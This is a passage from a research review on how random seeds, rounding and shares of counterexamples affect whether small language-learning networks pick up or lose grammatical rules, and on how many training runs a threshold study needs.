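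In the thread comparison, 16% of the pairs differed, whereas about 38% would have if the paired runs had been unrelated. So Ootani could still predict a good deal about the outcome from the seed. In the processor comparison, 19% of the pairs differed, not much less than the roughly 25% expected from unrelated runs. In a setup like this, the success rate is more dependable than the outcome of any single run. It is unknown whether rounding matters as much in large networks.

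These small differences could become large if a rule that gets slightly ahead grows faster than its rival. In a simple model, two rules start with strengths of 0.010 and 0.011 and grow until their strengths add up to 1, when no error remains to drive learning. If each rule's growth rate is proportional to its strength times the remaining error, the lead stays at 10%, and the final strengths are 0.48 and 0.52. If the growth rate depends on the square of the strength instead, they end at about 0.10 and 0.90. In this model, a small early lead decides the outcome only if a rule's growth rate increases more than in proportion to its strength.

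Some evidence supports such lock-in. Chou and Hoang's one-layer, one-head networks learned the easy rule early at 10% counterexamples, and none stopped using it within 15,000 epochs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, so which one dominates depends on chance. This would explain why runs of their larger Qwen model did not split into clear groups.

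But networks often don't keep the rule they follow first. Easy features usually dominate early in training, so seeds differ less in which rule the network follows first than in whether and when it switches. In runs on the original question-formation data, every network first followed the simpler rule completely, and the seeds diverged only later. Chou and Hoang's networks with stronger weight decay often lost the exact rule after reaching 100%.

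A network can also lose a rule while its training data stay the same. When Li and Sreedhar trained on web text instead of children's stories, one network correctly chose *she* after a girl's name on 94% of test items by update 925, but on almost none by update 3,500. They then added many more sentences that supported the rule, concentrated in the period before the collapse. One of three networks kept the rule while the extra sentences lasted and lost it afterwards, so in that network the rule depended on continued support from the data.

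No experiment here tests the self-reinforcement idea directly. A direct test would be to strengthen one rule slightly early in training, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether more networks end up following that rule.

### How many runs does a threshold need?

The number of runs a study needs depends on what it claims. To find out whether an outcome occurs at all, it needs enough runs to be likely to see it. If 10% of runs fail, three runs with different seeds will include no failures 73% of the time, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports an example from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. One training method had three seeds, and a run that collapsed to 0.9% appeared only in the last batch of experiments. The paper concludes that three to six seeds were enough to show that such collapses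 happen, but not how often.

Comparing success rates takes many more runs. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a study needs roughly the following number at each of two counterexample shares:

| Success rates to distinguish | Runs at each share |
|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | just over 20 |
| 40% and 60% | just under 100 |
| 45% and 55% | about 390 |

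*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) estimates that fewer seeds are needed to detect a difference in the share that learn a task, 93 for 10 percentage points and 369 for 5 points. One of the two networks it compares never learned the task, so only the other's results varied. Retesting the same trained networks would have done little to reduce the variation in their final scores, because most of it came from real differences between seeds.

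For small networks, about 30 runs at each share of counterexamples is a reasonable minimum. This gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points, which is enough to follow a large change in the odds but not to locate its midpoint precisely. The study also needs several closely spaced shares on both sides of the suspected switch point, because 30 runs at 1% and 30 at 50% would show that something changed but not whether it changed suddenly.

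Researchers can follow the same seed across counterexample shares to tell whether every run changes steeply or the odds of each outcome change gradually. They can keep the starting weights and data order fixed while turning more and more of the same training examples into counterexamples. This comparison is harder when model size varies because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to networks of different sizes. If nearly all the seeds switch at about the same share, the threshold depends on the setup rather than the seed. If each seed switches at its own share, the average will change gradually even though every run changes suddenly. Given Ootani's rounding results, researchers could also repeat some of these runs with the same seed.

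Four plots would let a reader check the claim:

- every run's score at every share, as separate dots
- the success rate at each share, with its margin of error
- a continuous measure, such as the margin between the two rules' answers, beside the accuracy
- the reversed-set score of individual runs over the whole of training.

Any cut-off for success also needs checking. Ootani repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy. The overall pattern was the same, but at the best setting for weight decay, the share of runs counted as successful fell from 90% with the 70% cut-off to 70% with the 80% cut-off.

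No experiment described here that varied the share of counterexamples meets all these conditions. Chou and Hoang used enough seeds but tested only three shares. Sabatelli tested seven shares of exceptions with 20 seeds, but reported averages with confidence bands, which can't show whether the runs formed two groups. The same is true of the averages behind BabyBERTa's gradual decline. Li and Sreedhar reported every run at six shares of the *a*/*an* exceptions, but used only three seeds.
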